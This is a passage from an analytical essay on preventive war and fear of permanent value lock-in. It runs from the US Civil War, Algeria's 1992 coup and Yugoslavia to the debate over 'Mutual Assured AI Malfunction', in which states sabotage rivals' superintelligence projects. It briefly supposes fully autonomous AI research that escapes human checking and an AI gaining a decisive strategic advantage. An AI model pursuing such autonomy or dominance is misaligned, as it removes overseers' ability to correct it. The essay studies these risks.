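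They also disagree about whether rival world orders make war likely. Trachtenberg thinks each superpower would have liked its system to spread but would not risk war for it, so a divided Europe should have been stable apart from the problem of Germany. Richard Betts replies that Trachtenberg underestimates ideology on both sides, and that governments need not put stability ahead of the question of how the whole world should live. The peace that followed supports Trachtenberg's view, but nuclear weapons helped to keep it. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed the United States could safely achieve dominance.

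### The slave states and the Senate

The slaveholders of the American South feared something closer to lock-in, because they expected their way of life to end permanently. The system they were defending was itself a lock-in for the nearly four million people it enslaved, who had no power to change it.

In *American Civil War Project*, the political scientist Barry Weingast argues that an informal rule of having as many slave states as free states had kept the peace for decades. The North had more people and therefore more seats in the House of Representatives, but every state had two senators, so this balance let the South block any law against slavery. Each side had eight states in 1796, and from then until 1850 Congress kept the numbers equal by admitting new states in pairs. Most Northerners saw little point in attacking slavery when the attempt was bound to fail.

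Congress could not fully control the balance between free and slave states, because settlers moved for their own reasons, such as cotton prices or wars in Europe. By the 1850s the growth of the cotton economy had made enslaved workers so expensive that using them in the West was no longer profitable. Immigrants were also filling the North. California became a free state in 1850 without a slave state to match it, and an attempt to make Kansas a slave state failed. By 1860 there were eighteen free states and fifteen slave states, so the North had 36 senators and the South 30. That November, Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without carrying a single Southern state, and the South also lost the protection of a presidential veto.

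Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it already existed. Weingast thinks slaveholders still had good reason to be afraid, because Lincoln could not bind the next president to his promise. The South had lost its veto, so it had to trust that the promise would be kept.

The danger was not immediate, however, because an amendment to abolish slavery needed the approval of three-quarters of the states, and the fifteen slave states could have blocked one until the Union had sixty states. But slaveholders feared a gradual process that would start long before then. Jefferson Davis, who became president of the Confederacy, said that excluding slavery from the western territories would make property in slaves so insecure that it would lose most of its value.

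The economist Herschel Grossman (2003), in *and six hundred thousand men were dead*, thinks the loss of the old balance explains only half of what happened. It doesn't explain why the two sides failed to agree on a new one, though several were proposed. The Southern politician John C. Calhoun had suggested two presidents, one for each section and each with a veto. In December 1860 Senator John Crittenden proposed constitutional amendments to protect slavery where it existed and in the southern part of the territories, but both sides rejected his plan. Congress then passed an amendment that would have prevented any later amendment from giving Congress power over slavery in the states. Lincoln accepted it, but seven states had already seceded.

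Grossman's explanation is that the issue had become too important to both sides compared with the cost of fighting. Let X be how much of its programme the winner of an election carries out, from 0 to 1. Let Q be the North's chance of winning a war, C_S the cost of war to the South and A_S how much the South cares about the issue. The South accepts the election result only if it expects

X ≤ Q + C_S / A_S.

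The more the South cares, the less the North may do with its victory. But the North must also be willing to keep to that limit. Grossman points out that it might be impossible to fully reverse a policy once the North had carried it out. For example, if people had already gained their freedom, the South might not be able to enslave them all again even if it won.

As an invented example, suppose the North has a 70 per cent chance of winning, a war costs each side 10, and half of the Northern programme would survive even a later Southern victory. If the issue is worth 100 to each side, the South accepts any limit X up to 0.8. The North can expect 0.75 from breaking the limit and fighting, so a limit between 0.75 and 0.8 would satisfy both. If the issue is worth 200 to each side, the South accepts only up to 0.75 while the North expects 0.8 from breaking the limit, so no limit works. If a Southern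 victory could completely reverse the programme, a limit between 0.65 and 0.75 would work even with the higher stakes. In this example, war therefore requires both high stakes and a change that is hard to reverse, and a permanent lock-in would provide both.

The North had a preventive motive too. Grossman cites the historian Robert Fogel's argument that letting the Confederacy go would only have postponed a war over slavery's expansion until the South had a better chance of winning.

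Eleven states seceded, and in April 1861 the Confederacy opened fire on Fort Sumter. The slave states could have blocked abolition for generations by staying in the Union. Instead they left and started a war that permanently ended slavery four years later. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* notes that the war removed slavery as a source of political division and let a stable democracy return, though only for white men.

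### Algeria's cancelled election

In the first round of Algeria's parliamentary election, on 26 December 1991, the Islamic Salvation Front won 188 of the 231 seats decided. It needed only 28 of the remaining 199 for a majority. The second round was due on 16 January 1992, which gave the generals three weeks to decide whether to intervene. On 11 January the army forced President Chadli Bendjedid to resign, and the next day the authorities cancelled the election.

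The generals and many secular Algerians feared that the Front would use its majority to end elections and impose religious law. Its best-known preacher, Ali Belhadj, had called democracy a form of unbelief. Later that year an American official, Edward Djerejian, described the general worry as "one person, one vote, one time". Losing an election is usually bearable because there will be another one, but if the Front ended elections, its opponents would have no later chance to vote it out.

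Other members of the Islamic Salvation Front had promised to respect the law, and nobody could be sure which side would prevail. The Front had run most of Algeria's large towns since 1990, but a town council can't abolish national elections, so that record was weak evidence of what the Front would do if it controlled parliament.

The army also had less drastic options. It would still have had military superiority after the second round, and the constitution allowed the president to dissolve parliament. Hocine Aït Ahmed, a secular opposition leader whose party came second in seats, wanted the voting to continue. Waiting would have given the army more evidence about the Front, but it would also have given the Front time to win over soldiers and officials. Because the army acted first, nobody can know what the Front would have done in power.

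Weingast argues that powerful groups tend to turn to secession or a coup when elected officials threaten what matters most to them, and that successful constitutions prevent this by limiting what the winner can do. Algeria's constitution was new, and no government there had ever handed over power after losing an election, so the generals had little reason to trust such limits.

The coup succeeded in the narrow sense that the Front never governed. But the civil war that followed killed perhaps 150,000 people, and the army remained the real power behind the government. The army had feared a regime that voters could not remove, and it prevented one by denying voters their choice of government.

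### How a small fear can win support for violence

A few generals can cancel an election by themselves, but leaders need many followers to fight a war. In *The Rationality of Fear* (1999), Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast explain why people who would rather live in peace might support a leader who starts a war. They apply their model to Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s.

In the model, a leader who is about to lose power can gain by provoking violence with another group. The leader's own people don't know whether the other group wants to dominate them, and when violence breaks out, they can't be sure who started it. Most may think domination is unlikely, but if it would be catastrophic, a small chance of it is enough for them to support the leader.

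Suppose an ordinary person loses 5 by supporting violence and would lose 100 if another group dominated them. That person should support violence if the chance that the other group wants to dominate is above 5 per cent. At first the person thinks the chance is only 2 per cent, so their leader gets no support. Then clashes break out. Clashes were certain if the other group wants to dominate, and had a 25 per cent chance of happening if it does not, because the leader might provoke them. The person should now put the chance that the other group wants to dominate at about 7.5 per cent, so the leader gets their support.

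The clashes can win the person's support even though the person suspects the leader, as long as the suspicion isn't too strong. If the clashes had more than about a 39 per cent chance of happening anyway, they would be too weak as evidence to raise the person's estimate above 5 per cent, and the leader would get no support. If domination were permanent and meant a loss of 1,000, the threshold would be 0.5 per cent, and the original estimate of 2 per cent would be enough without any clashes. Lock-in could therefore make it much easier for an unpopular leader to win support for a preventive attack.

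The history of Yugoslavia makes the model plausible. During the Second World War, a fascist government in Croatia murdered hundreds of thousands of Serbs, so Serbs in Croatia already knew what the worst case looked like. When Croatia moved towards independence in 1990 and 1991, the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević could present every unfriendly act by its new government as a sign that mass killing was about to happen again.

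It also fits the secession of the slave states in some respects. Most white families in those states owned no slaves, but many feared what would happen to them if slavery ended. After the abolitionist John Brown tried to start a slave revolt in 1859, secessionists claimed that his raid showed what Northerners really wanted. Few Northerners had helped him, but white Southerners could not easily tell how many more would.

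However, ordinary people may matter less than the model assumes. The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Banality of "Ethnic War"* (2000) that small bands of thugs did much of the killing in Yugoslavia and Rwanda, while most people were bystanders or did as they were told. If he is right, a leader needs only enough fear to stop people from resisting.

### Restraint, and wars that made things worse

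Many governments have let a rival overtake them. Levy points out that Britain did not fight to stop the rise of the United States at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons. The nuclear cases are more striking because the shift in power was large and everyone could foresee it.

The United States and Britain were also fairly democratic. Randall Schweller claimed in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. Levy thinks this goes too far, but he agrees that democracies may be more reluctant to start one. He notes that an elected leader has to answer for a war fought now but can leave the consequences of waiting to a successor. A one-party state or a religious movement might not have this reason to wait.

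Levy suggests that a shift in power is more likely to provoke an attack if the declining side thinks the shift is permanent. Britain didn't attack Germany in the mid-1930s largely because it expected Germany's advantage to be temporary. British leaders also feared that even a successful attack would leave Europe with an illegitimate and unstable settlement. The role of Britain's expectation supports the idea that lock-in would be more dangerous than an ordinary shift, though one country's decision is weak evidence.

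None of these groups knew for certain that defeat would be permanent. Germany was a great military power again within twenty years of its defeat in 1918. White Southern leaders never got slavery back, but they regained control of their states and took the vote away from most Black citizens. Some losses were final, as when Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, but the losers could still hope beforehand for a different result. Certainty might make people more desperate, but perhaps less than one would expect, since slaveholders and Algerian generals acted drastically when permanent defeat was only probable.

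Starting a war out of fear has often brought about what the attacker feared. Japan is the clearest example besides the Confederacy and the Germany of 1914. It attacked the United States in 1941 because it expected American trade restrictions to ruin it, and within four years American troops were occupying Tokyo. Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor who unified Germany, had compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". But preventive wars don't always fail. Japan had gained a great deal by attacking a growing Russia in 1904. We may also remember the failures better, because after a successful preventive war nobody can show that the danger was real.

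These failures might not deter a government that feared lock-in. Levy cites evidence that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and he considers Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 a good example. Japan's leaders knew that the United States was far stronger, but they thought waiting would be worse.

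## Whether states would sabotage or attack a rival close to decisive AI

If A came close to AI that would give it a decisive strategic advantage, B would have much the same motive to act early as Germany's generals in 1914, or the Americans who wanted to use the atomic monopoly before it ended. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that B would sabotage A's project, and that A, expecting this, would not try for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrains nuclear powers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the company Scale AI.

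### How sabotage is supposed to keep the peace

B has reason to stop A's project whether or not it goes well, because a superintelligence that A can't control endangers everyone, and one that A does control leaves B at A's mercy. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no great power would simply wait. They think MAIM already describes the position of the United States and China, because each can find the other's data centres and neither can reliably protect its own.

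B would probably start with spying and then try secret sabotage, perhaps with an insider's help. Training runs often go wrong on their own, so A might not realise that anyone had interfered. If that failed, B could openly strike data centres or their power supply, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that missiles would be necessary. They compare the secret methods to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls such sabotage preemption, but it is really preventive action.

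Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, A would complete a decade of AI development in a year. In Powell's terms, that is a large and sudden shift in power, and A would find it very hard to compensate B for it.

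Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the standoff would need maintenance. Each side must know which actions would provoke the other and how it would respond, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Governments must keep large stocks of AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. Data centres should stand far from cities, and inspectors should be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Neither side should protect its data centres too well, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable to retaliation. Even then, Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but they hope it will give states time and a motive to agree on ways to check each other's projects.

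### Why A might try anyway

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected that A has little to fear from the threat, because it loses its project whether it gives in or B sabotages it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, made a similar point.

As an illustration, suppose state A gets 10 if it makes no bid for dominance, 20 if its bid succeeds, and 8 if its rival B sabotages the project, because A has wasted its money. A should try if its chance of succeeding is better than one in six, so B can deter A only if it could stop at least five attempts out of six. If sabotage would lead to a war that left A with nothing, A should try only if its chance is better than even. Nuclear deterrence is stronger because an attacker can expect to lose its cities.

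Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if A pressed on. A would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would show everyone what it intended. They also don't believe that a state would continue regardless of the consequences once it expected its rival to keep escalating. They may be right, but then the risk of a wider conflict deters A much more than the loss of some computers does.

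### Whether B could hit the right target in time

Mazarr doubts that B could carry out the threat. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI laboratories also have poor security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of their best chips for months or years.

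Both could be right about different kinds of attack, because destroying a country's whole AI industry is much harder than delaying one project that depends on a few sites. Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 showed that such sites are vulnerable to conventional weapons, but neither of those countries has nuclear weapons. The opportunity for sabotage may also pass. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and hardware, and methods for training one system across many sites, will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, so they conclude that sabotage could slow AI but not stop it permanently.

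B must also decide when to act, and Mazarr sees no obvious threshold. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that A could expand its computing capacity and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Even the automation of AI research is gradual. Rendall and colleagues think it is arguably already in its early stages, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering.

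Hendrycks and Khoja reserve the term "recursion" for fully autonomous research, which they think would justify sabotage. They add that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, though nobody has tested how devastating it would have to be. But everyone would notice a power outage across the United States, while B might not notice when A's researchers stopped checking what their AI systems were doing.

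According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis fears that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before a rival could respond. They reply that in most projections it would take months or years. If Abecassis is right, the rival has to act before the recursion starts, on weaker evidence.

Mazarr thinks B's intelligence about A's progress would hardly be good enough to justify a war. B might also attack the wrong place. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, a state wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has started to hide its work. Delaney is more hopeful about espionage, since he doubts that American laboratories could keep China out. However, he notes that it is much easier to find out what a new system can do than to predict how it will affect the balance of power.

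Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could cause premature attacks, but say any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. This is a reasonable defence of their advice to open data centres to inspection, but it does not show that the standoff would be stable before anyone took that advice. They also concede that escalation would be unavoidable if states were rational and did not cooperate.

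Delaney breaks the argument into three steps and gives each a probability, taking the United States as the leader:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | about 70% |
| If so, China attacks or sabotages American AI and delays it by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

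He multiplies these probabilities to get a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM will slow AI development as its proponents expect. The same estimates imply a 17 per cent chance that China interferes and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). These are one researcher's guesses, and he treats the steps as largely independent although he thinks they influence each other. If they are roughly right, sabotage would lead to a dangerous confrontation in two cases for every three in which it leads to restraint.

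### What leaders would have to believe

Patell and Guest note that writers differ greatly over how likely preventive conflict is, and they place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Two other RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025), are near the low end. They examined three scenarios for preventive war in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and found a low probability of war. They kept this conclusion in the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

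Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the revised version. Jack Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and writes a newsletter about AI research. The framework asks how large and lasting a shift in power leaders expect, whether force could prevent it, what force would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. For advanced AI, the variables work out roughly as follows:

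| Variable | An attack is more likely if | An attack is less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| **Shift in power** | AI brings explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage to whoever is first | AI spreads slowly and others have time to catch up |
| **Effectiveness of force** | The rival depends on a few vital sites | The rival has many well-protected sites and spare capacity |
| **Cost of force** | The attacker expects to avoid a general war | An attack would probably lead to a general war |
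| **Expected conflict** | The rival seems bent on the attacker's destruction | The attacker expects to be able to live with a stronger rival |

An attack becomes a serious possibility only when leaders believe that AI will change the balance of power irreversibly and leave them at the mercy of a deadly enemy. They must also believe that they can prevent this by force without starting a general war that would be just as bad. Few leaders are likely to believe all of this about a rival with nuclear weapons.

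The prospect of lock-in would affect only some of these beliefs. Lock-in would make the shift in power permanent and, if A's values are hostile, make A more frightening, but it would not make A's data centres easier to destroy or a general war less terrible.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power to stop an apparently harmless activity, and they are unsure whether cyberattacks could stop it instead. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also point to Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could make a crisis there more likely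 to become a war, and Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once such a war had begun.

Past cases suggest that a victim's ability to retaliate strongly affects whether states attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, but decided against it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons either. These cases make sabotage of a weak state's AI project easy to imagine, but they are poor evidence that a state would bomb data centres in nuclear-armed China or the United States.

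A state may have little to lose by attempting covert sabotage. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that an attacker in that position has little reason not to try, even if the attempt will probably fail. It may also be hard to prove who was responsible, so threats of retaliation are less likely to deter sabotage. Delaney notes that governments already treat cyberattacks as fairly normal, while missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI industry would break with all recent practice. B is therefore much more likely to interfere secretly with A's project than to attack it openly. Whether B then goes further depends on whether A notices and how A responds.

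China may not want to interfere at all. Mueller suggests that it might let the United States make the breakthrough, steal the results, and put them to better use. Sabotage would defeat that plan. But the plan makes sense only if coming second is bearable, and it would not be after a worldwide lock-in.

The leader in AI may have a stronger reason to attack than the rival behind it. Burdette and Demelash find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This may be because a state with AGI would know from experience how powerful AGI is, and might expect its new weapons to protect it from retaliation. The leader would then attack its rival to stop it from catching up. The rival would have reason to fear this beforehand, which strengthens its motive to sabotage the leader first.

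### Should data centres be vulnerable?

MAIM depends on keeping data centres vulnerable, while Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading them out and protecting them. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also favours a more resilient AI industry, as part of a strategy that aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. The disagreement is about whether one state is more likely to make a bid for dominance, which vulnerability discourages, or its rival is more likely to attack, which protection discourages.

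Partial protection against sabotage can make A more willing to bid without deterring B from attacking. Suppose protection raises A's chance of surviving sabotage from 10 to 40 per cent. With the numbers used above, A needed a chance of at least one in six, so it now makes a bid that it would not have made before. B's chance of stopping A falls from 90 to 60 per cent, but B still attacks, because in the earlier example of a permanent lock-in it was willing to fight for a 20 per cent chance of restoring the balance when fighting meant a loss of 1.

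If B would lose 5 by fighting instead of 1, it needs a chance of success above 60 per cent, and the same protection is just enough to stop it. Protection is therefore most useful against a rival that already has a lot to lose by attacking, and would have to be almost perfect to stop one that expects permanent defeat and would lose little by attacking.

Security that stops cyberattacks and theft could also backfire by pushing rivals towards military force. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost all hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. Delaney similarly argues that supporters of MAIM should not want the strongest possible cybersecurity, because a rival that can use cyberattacks is less likely to resort to missiles.

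### Could AI cancel nuclear retaliation?

Much of this depends on whether A's AI could put B at its mercy. In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that it probably could not if B has well-protected nuclear weapons. North Korea has only 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Even if AI made A's economy ten times larger, A could not march into B's capital without risking its own cities.

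To escape this, A would need either to destroy all of B's nuclear weapons at once or to build an almost perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find B's submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores and destroy them at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and A could never rehearse the whole attack. If there were 1,000 essential steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them worked would be only about 37 per cent. Fearon thinks even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate such odds, because it would have no real attacks to learn from.

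B would also adapt. It could add decoys, move its weapons at random, and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Fearon mentions a colleague's suggestion to put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Superior or Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. If A built an excellent missile shield, B could find ways to deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

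Hendrycks and colleagues see more potential in AI. They imagine sensors that would reveal every submarine in the ocean, or AI systems that could locate every mobile launcher. Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle the question, and compare people speculating about a superintelligence's methods to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it supports neither side. Fearon has at least identified specific obstacles that A would have to overcome, and B could add more while A was still working on them.

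If Fearon is right, B has less reason to attack, because A's success would not lead to conquest. He describes a serious crisis between nuclear powers as more like an auction than a wrestling match. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker. A government about to lose its values permanently would care a great deal, so its threat to retaliate would be more believable, and A should be more careful about pushing it that far.

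But leaders act on what they believe about AI, and their beliefs could be wrong. Mueller thinks stability depends more on what leaders expect AGI to do than on what it can do. If B wrongly thinks that A is about to neutralise B's nuclear weapons, Fearon's argument won't make anyone safer unless someone persuades B that it is right. Fearon also accepts that efforts to protect nuclear forces from AI could create new dangers, including in a crisis.

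### Which loss do governments fear?

Writers often treat losing security and permanently losing one's values as the same fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that MAIM seems to assume that states put their survival and security first, and Katzke and Futerman make the same assumption in their model. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to discussing lock-in when they warn that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime" and that the first mover's advantage might last indefinitely, but they use these possibilities mainly to explain why rivals would fear for their survival.

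Delaney's idea of being almost powerless also covers both fears. He counts China as almost powerless if the Communist Party loses power or if China is no longer a great power. China could lose its rank while the Party stayed in power and kept the political system, or a new government could replace the Party while China remained as strong as ever.

Nuclear weapons protect a country's security much better than its values. B can threaten retaliation if A's army crosses its border, but it can hardly threaten nuclear war if its own citizens start to agree with A. Fearon recognises that an AI able to persuade large majorities of anything would have a godlike, irresistible power. He considers this fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead. If he is wrong, B could lose its way of life even while its nuclear arsenal remains intact.

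A country that feared only for its values would be happy to see a like-minded ally win the race to decisive AI, while one that feared only for its security would still have some reason to worry. For example, Britain might accept an American monopoly on superintelligence, even if China would risk a war to prevent it.

Some people want to stop these projects because they fear the AI itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow narrowly targeted air strikes as a last resort against a state building superintelligence. A government with this fear should be willing to stop its own project too. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation. A government that instead fears A's values has a reason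 to sabotage A's project and continue its own.

Some evidence suggests that governments see AI as a contest for power. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. But all three may have been concerned with military strength, wealth or prestige, without considering permanent value lock-in.

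The evidence about China suggests less alarm. China has shown little public sign of racing, and Delaney believes that influential figures there are more likely than those in America to doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, assume that Chinese security analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do, though they give no direct evidence for this.

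China's rulers worry about foreign values. In 2013 the Communist Party circulated an internal directive, known as Document Number Nine, that warned officials against Western ideas such as constitutional democracy and an independent press. The party feared that persuasion could undermine its political system, and AI could make that fear worse. But the directive was not about AI, and a party can fear losing power without believing that the loss would be permanent. *NSC 68*, an American policy paper from 1950, came closer to expressing that belief.

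Public statements may not reveal what leaders really fear. A government that thought a rival was close to lock-in might keep quiet while it prepared to act, and one that wanted money for its own AI industry might exaggerate the danger. According to Clark, advisers who convince leaders that AGI will be as powerful as its developers expect may make a preventive attack more likely, but if they say nothing, the leaders will be unprepared when it arrives.

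## Whether a balance of power can survive the prospect of lock-in

If governments did come to fear lock-in, the balance of power between them might break down. The argument that it would has five premises:

1. One actor could permanently lock in its values for everyone.
2. Its rivals expect this.
3. Losing would be far worse for them than a costly conflict.
4. No promise that the winner makes beforehand will bind it afterwards.
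5. Early action, whether by force, sabotage or racing, has a fair chance of working.

If all five are true, each actor seems to have reason to act before the others do, and the balance cannot last.

### How well the premises hold up

Nobody knows whether a worldwide lock-in is possible. A dominant institution could probably make its values last, but well-hidden nuclear weapons might keep any institution from becoming dominant. The stability of the balance depends more on whether rivals believe lock-in is possible than on whether it is. A government that wrongly dismisses the danger will stay calm until it is too late to act.

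The prospect of permanent loss sharply lowers the suspicion a government can tolerate, but only if the two sides' values are far apart and war would be less terrible than life under the winner. Two nuclear powers with moderately different values probably don't meet these conditions.

The premise about promises is the strongest, because after a lock-in the loser can't punish the winner for breaking one. But the premise covers only promises, and a small share would satisfy a weak rival if something other than the winner's goodwill guaranteed it. Whether anything could guarantee it depends largely on what power the loser keeps.

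The premise of early action is the most doubtful one when it means open force between nuclear powers, but it is much more plausible when it means secret sabotage. It may also hold only briefly, after B can tell which of A's projects matters and before A can protect itself.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow when there are more than two actors. Suppose B attacks A and wins, but uses up half its strength. C stayed out of the war and is now the strongest of the three, so it can lock in its own values. B would then lose to C instead of A, so it may be safer not to attack.

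### Survival and peace

A stable balance of power can mean one in which no actor disappears, or one in which no war breaks out. In the eighteenth century Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia fought one another repeatedly, and all five survived. Poland did not survive, and its disappearance helped keep the others at peace. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria avoided war with one another partly by each taking some of Poland's territory.

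Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, make a similar distinction between a system in which no nation's existence is in danger and one in which no nation's resources are in danger. When rivals fear lock-in, an actor's existence has to include its values. B has ceased to exist in this sense if it no longer has any say over the values it lives under, even if all its people are alive and well.

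The world could therefore stay peaceful until lock-in if A's power grew so slowly that B never found a war worthwhile. Alternatively, constant sabotage and small wars could stop every attempt at lock-in. People who fear lock-in more than war would choose the second world.

### Why threatened states survive

Balance-of-power theory already covers permanent defeat. In *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, Wagner (1986) studies states that can absorb each other's resources and that never return once they lose everything. He finds that systems of two to five states can still be stable.

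Suppose A has 40 per cent of the world's resources, B has 35 and C has 25, and any side with more than half can defeat the rest. If A and B attack C together, each has to watch how much the other takes. Once A has taken 11 points from C, it has 51 and can defeat B, so B has to change sides and rescue C before that happens. Wagner concludes that victims often keep their independence because the attackers can't stop each other from taking advantage of the division of the victim's resources. He suggests that the American and Soviet quarrel over Germany after 1945 may be an example.

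C can also protect itself by giving A 10 points. A then has exactly half the total, so the others can't defeat it, but it can't defeat them either. B has to leave C alone, because a war between them would let A take the little it needs to pass the halfway mark. C loses 10 points instead of 25. Niou and Ordeshook developed this idea, but Wagner replies that it works only if B has no chance to respond, because otherwise B can make C a better offer and the two can combine against A.

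C survives because its 25 points decide whether A or B wins. Not every small state can save itself this way. A state with 10 points beside three states with 30 each could not affect who wins, since any two of the larger states have a majority without it.

Wagner also finds that conflict of interest makes a system more stable. If one state's gain is always another's loss, every state has a reason to stop any other from growing. Niou and Ordeshook's leaders also have a reason for caution, because they think about the later contests their wars and alliances will lead to. Fear of lock-in would strengthen both motives, because every other state would expect to lose more if A won. This fear might therefore hold a coalition against A together, and permanent defeat does not by itself make a balance of power unstable.

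Wagner finds that the system may become less stable if states get better at making binding agreements. If A and B could sign an unbreakable contract to divide C so that each ended up with 50 points, neither would have to worry about the other's share, so neither would rescue C. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might enable countries to make binding commitments. Such commitments would weaken the premise that no promise binds the winner, but they would also help two leading powers lock in a joint settlement at everyone else's expense.

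### When power grows too fast for a coalition

In Wagner's model, a rescue takes time, so how many resources the victim has left depends on how quickly the attackers can absorb them compared with how quickly other states can redirect their own.

Suppose A starts with 40 per cent of the world's power, and the others need six months to notice that it is growing, agree on what to do, and act. If A gains one point a month, it will have 46 per cent when they act, and together they will still be stronger. If A gains three points a month, it will have 58 per cent, and they will be too late. The coalition fails if A gains more than about 1.7 points a month.

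A standing alliance could act sooner. But if B and C permanently combined their 60 per cent under one command, A would have good reason to fear that they were preparing a lock-in themselves.

Apart from the problem of speed, A's gains may be hard to detect. In Wagner's model, a state gains by taking something from another, so the victim knows at once and can call for help. But A could gain through its own research, without taking anything from another state. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that governments are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance. One side might even enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had compromised its systems. B and C could therefore combine too late, or against the wrong rival.

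Third states do not always help prevent war, even when there is plenty of time. Krainin's *Multilateral War Bargaining* models three states that have complete information and bargain only once. They always avoid war, though the threat of it affects which states side together, and a strong ally demands a larger share in return for its help. Gallop (2016) also assumes complete information and rules out commitment problems, yet finds that a third state can make war unavoidable.

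### Whether the balance lasts in the long run

A balance of power that holds this year may still fail eventually. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) models any number of countries whose military strength changes partly by chance. In the model, if the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and soon spreads to all of them.

Wiseman (2016), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, explains a similar result for companies that leave the market for good if they go bankrupt. In a price war of the 1820s, Cornelius Vanderbilt's steamboat line carried passengers between New Jersey and Manhattan for free and gave them dinner, until its poorer competitor collapsed. A company that is strong today has reason to start such a war because its rival may be stronger later. A promise of future profits can't prevent this, because the companies face the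 same commitment problem as A and B.

The same reasoning applies to states. Suppose two patient states share a prize of 100 and take turns being stronger, and the stronger one has a 70 per cent chance of winning everything in a war. Each can wait until it is stronger and then attack, so neither will accept a peace worth less than about 70. They can't both have 70 out of 100, so whichever is stronger now attacks. If war would destroy 30 per cent of the prize, however, each could expect only 49 from fighting, and both would accept an equal division.

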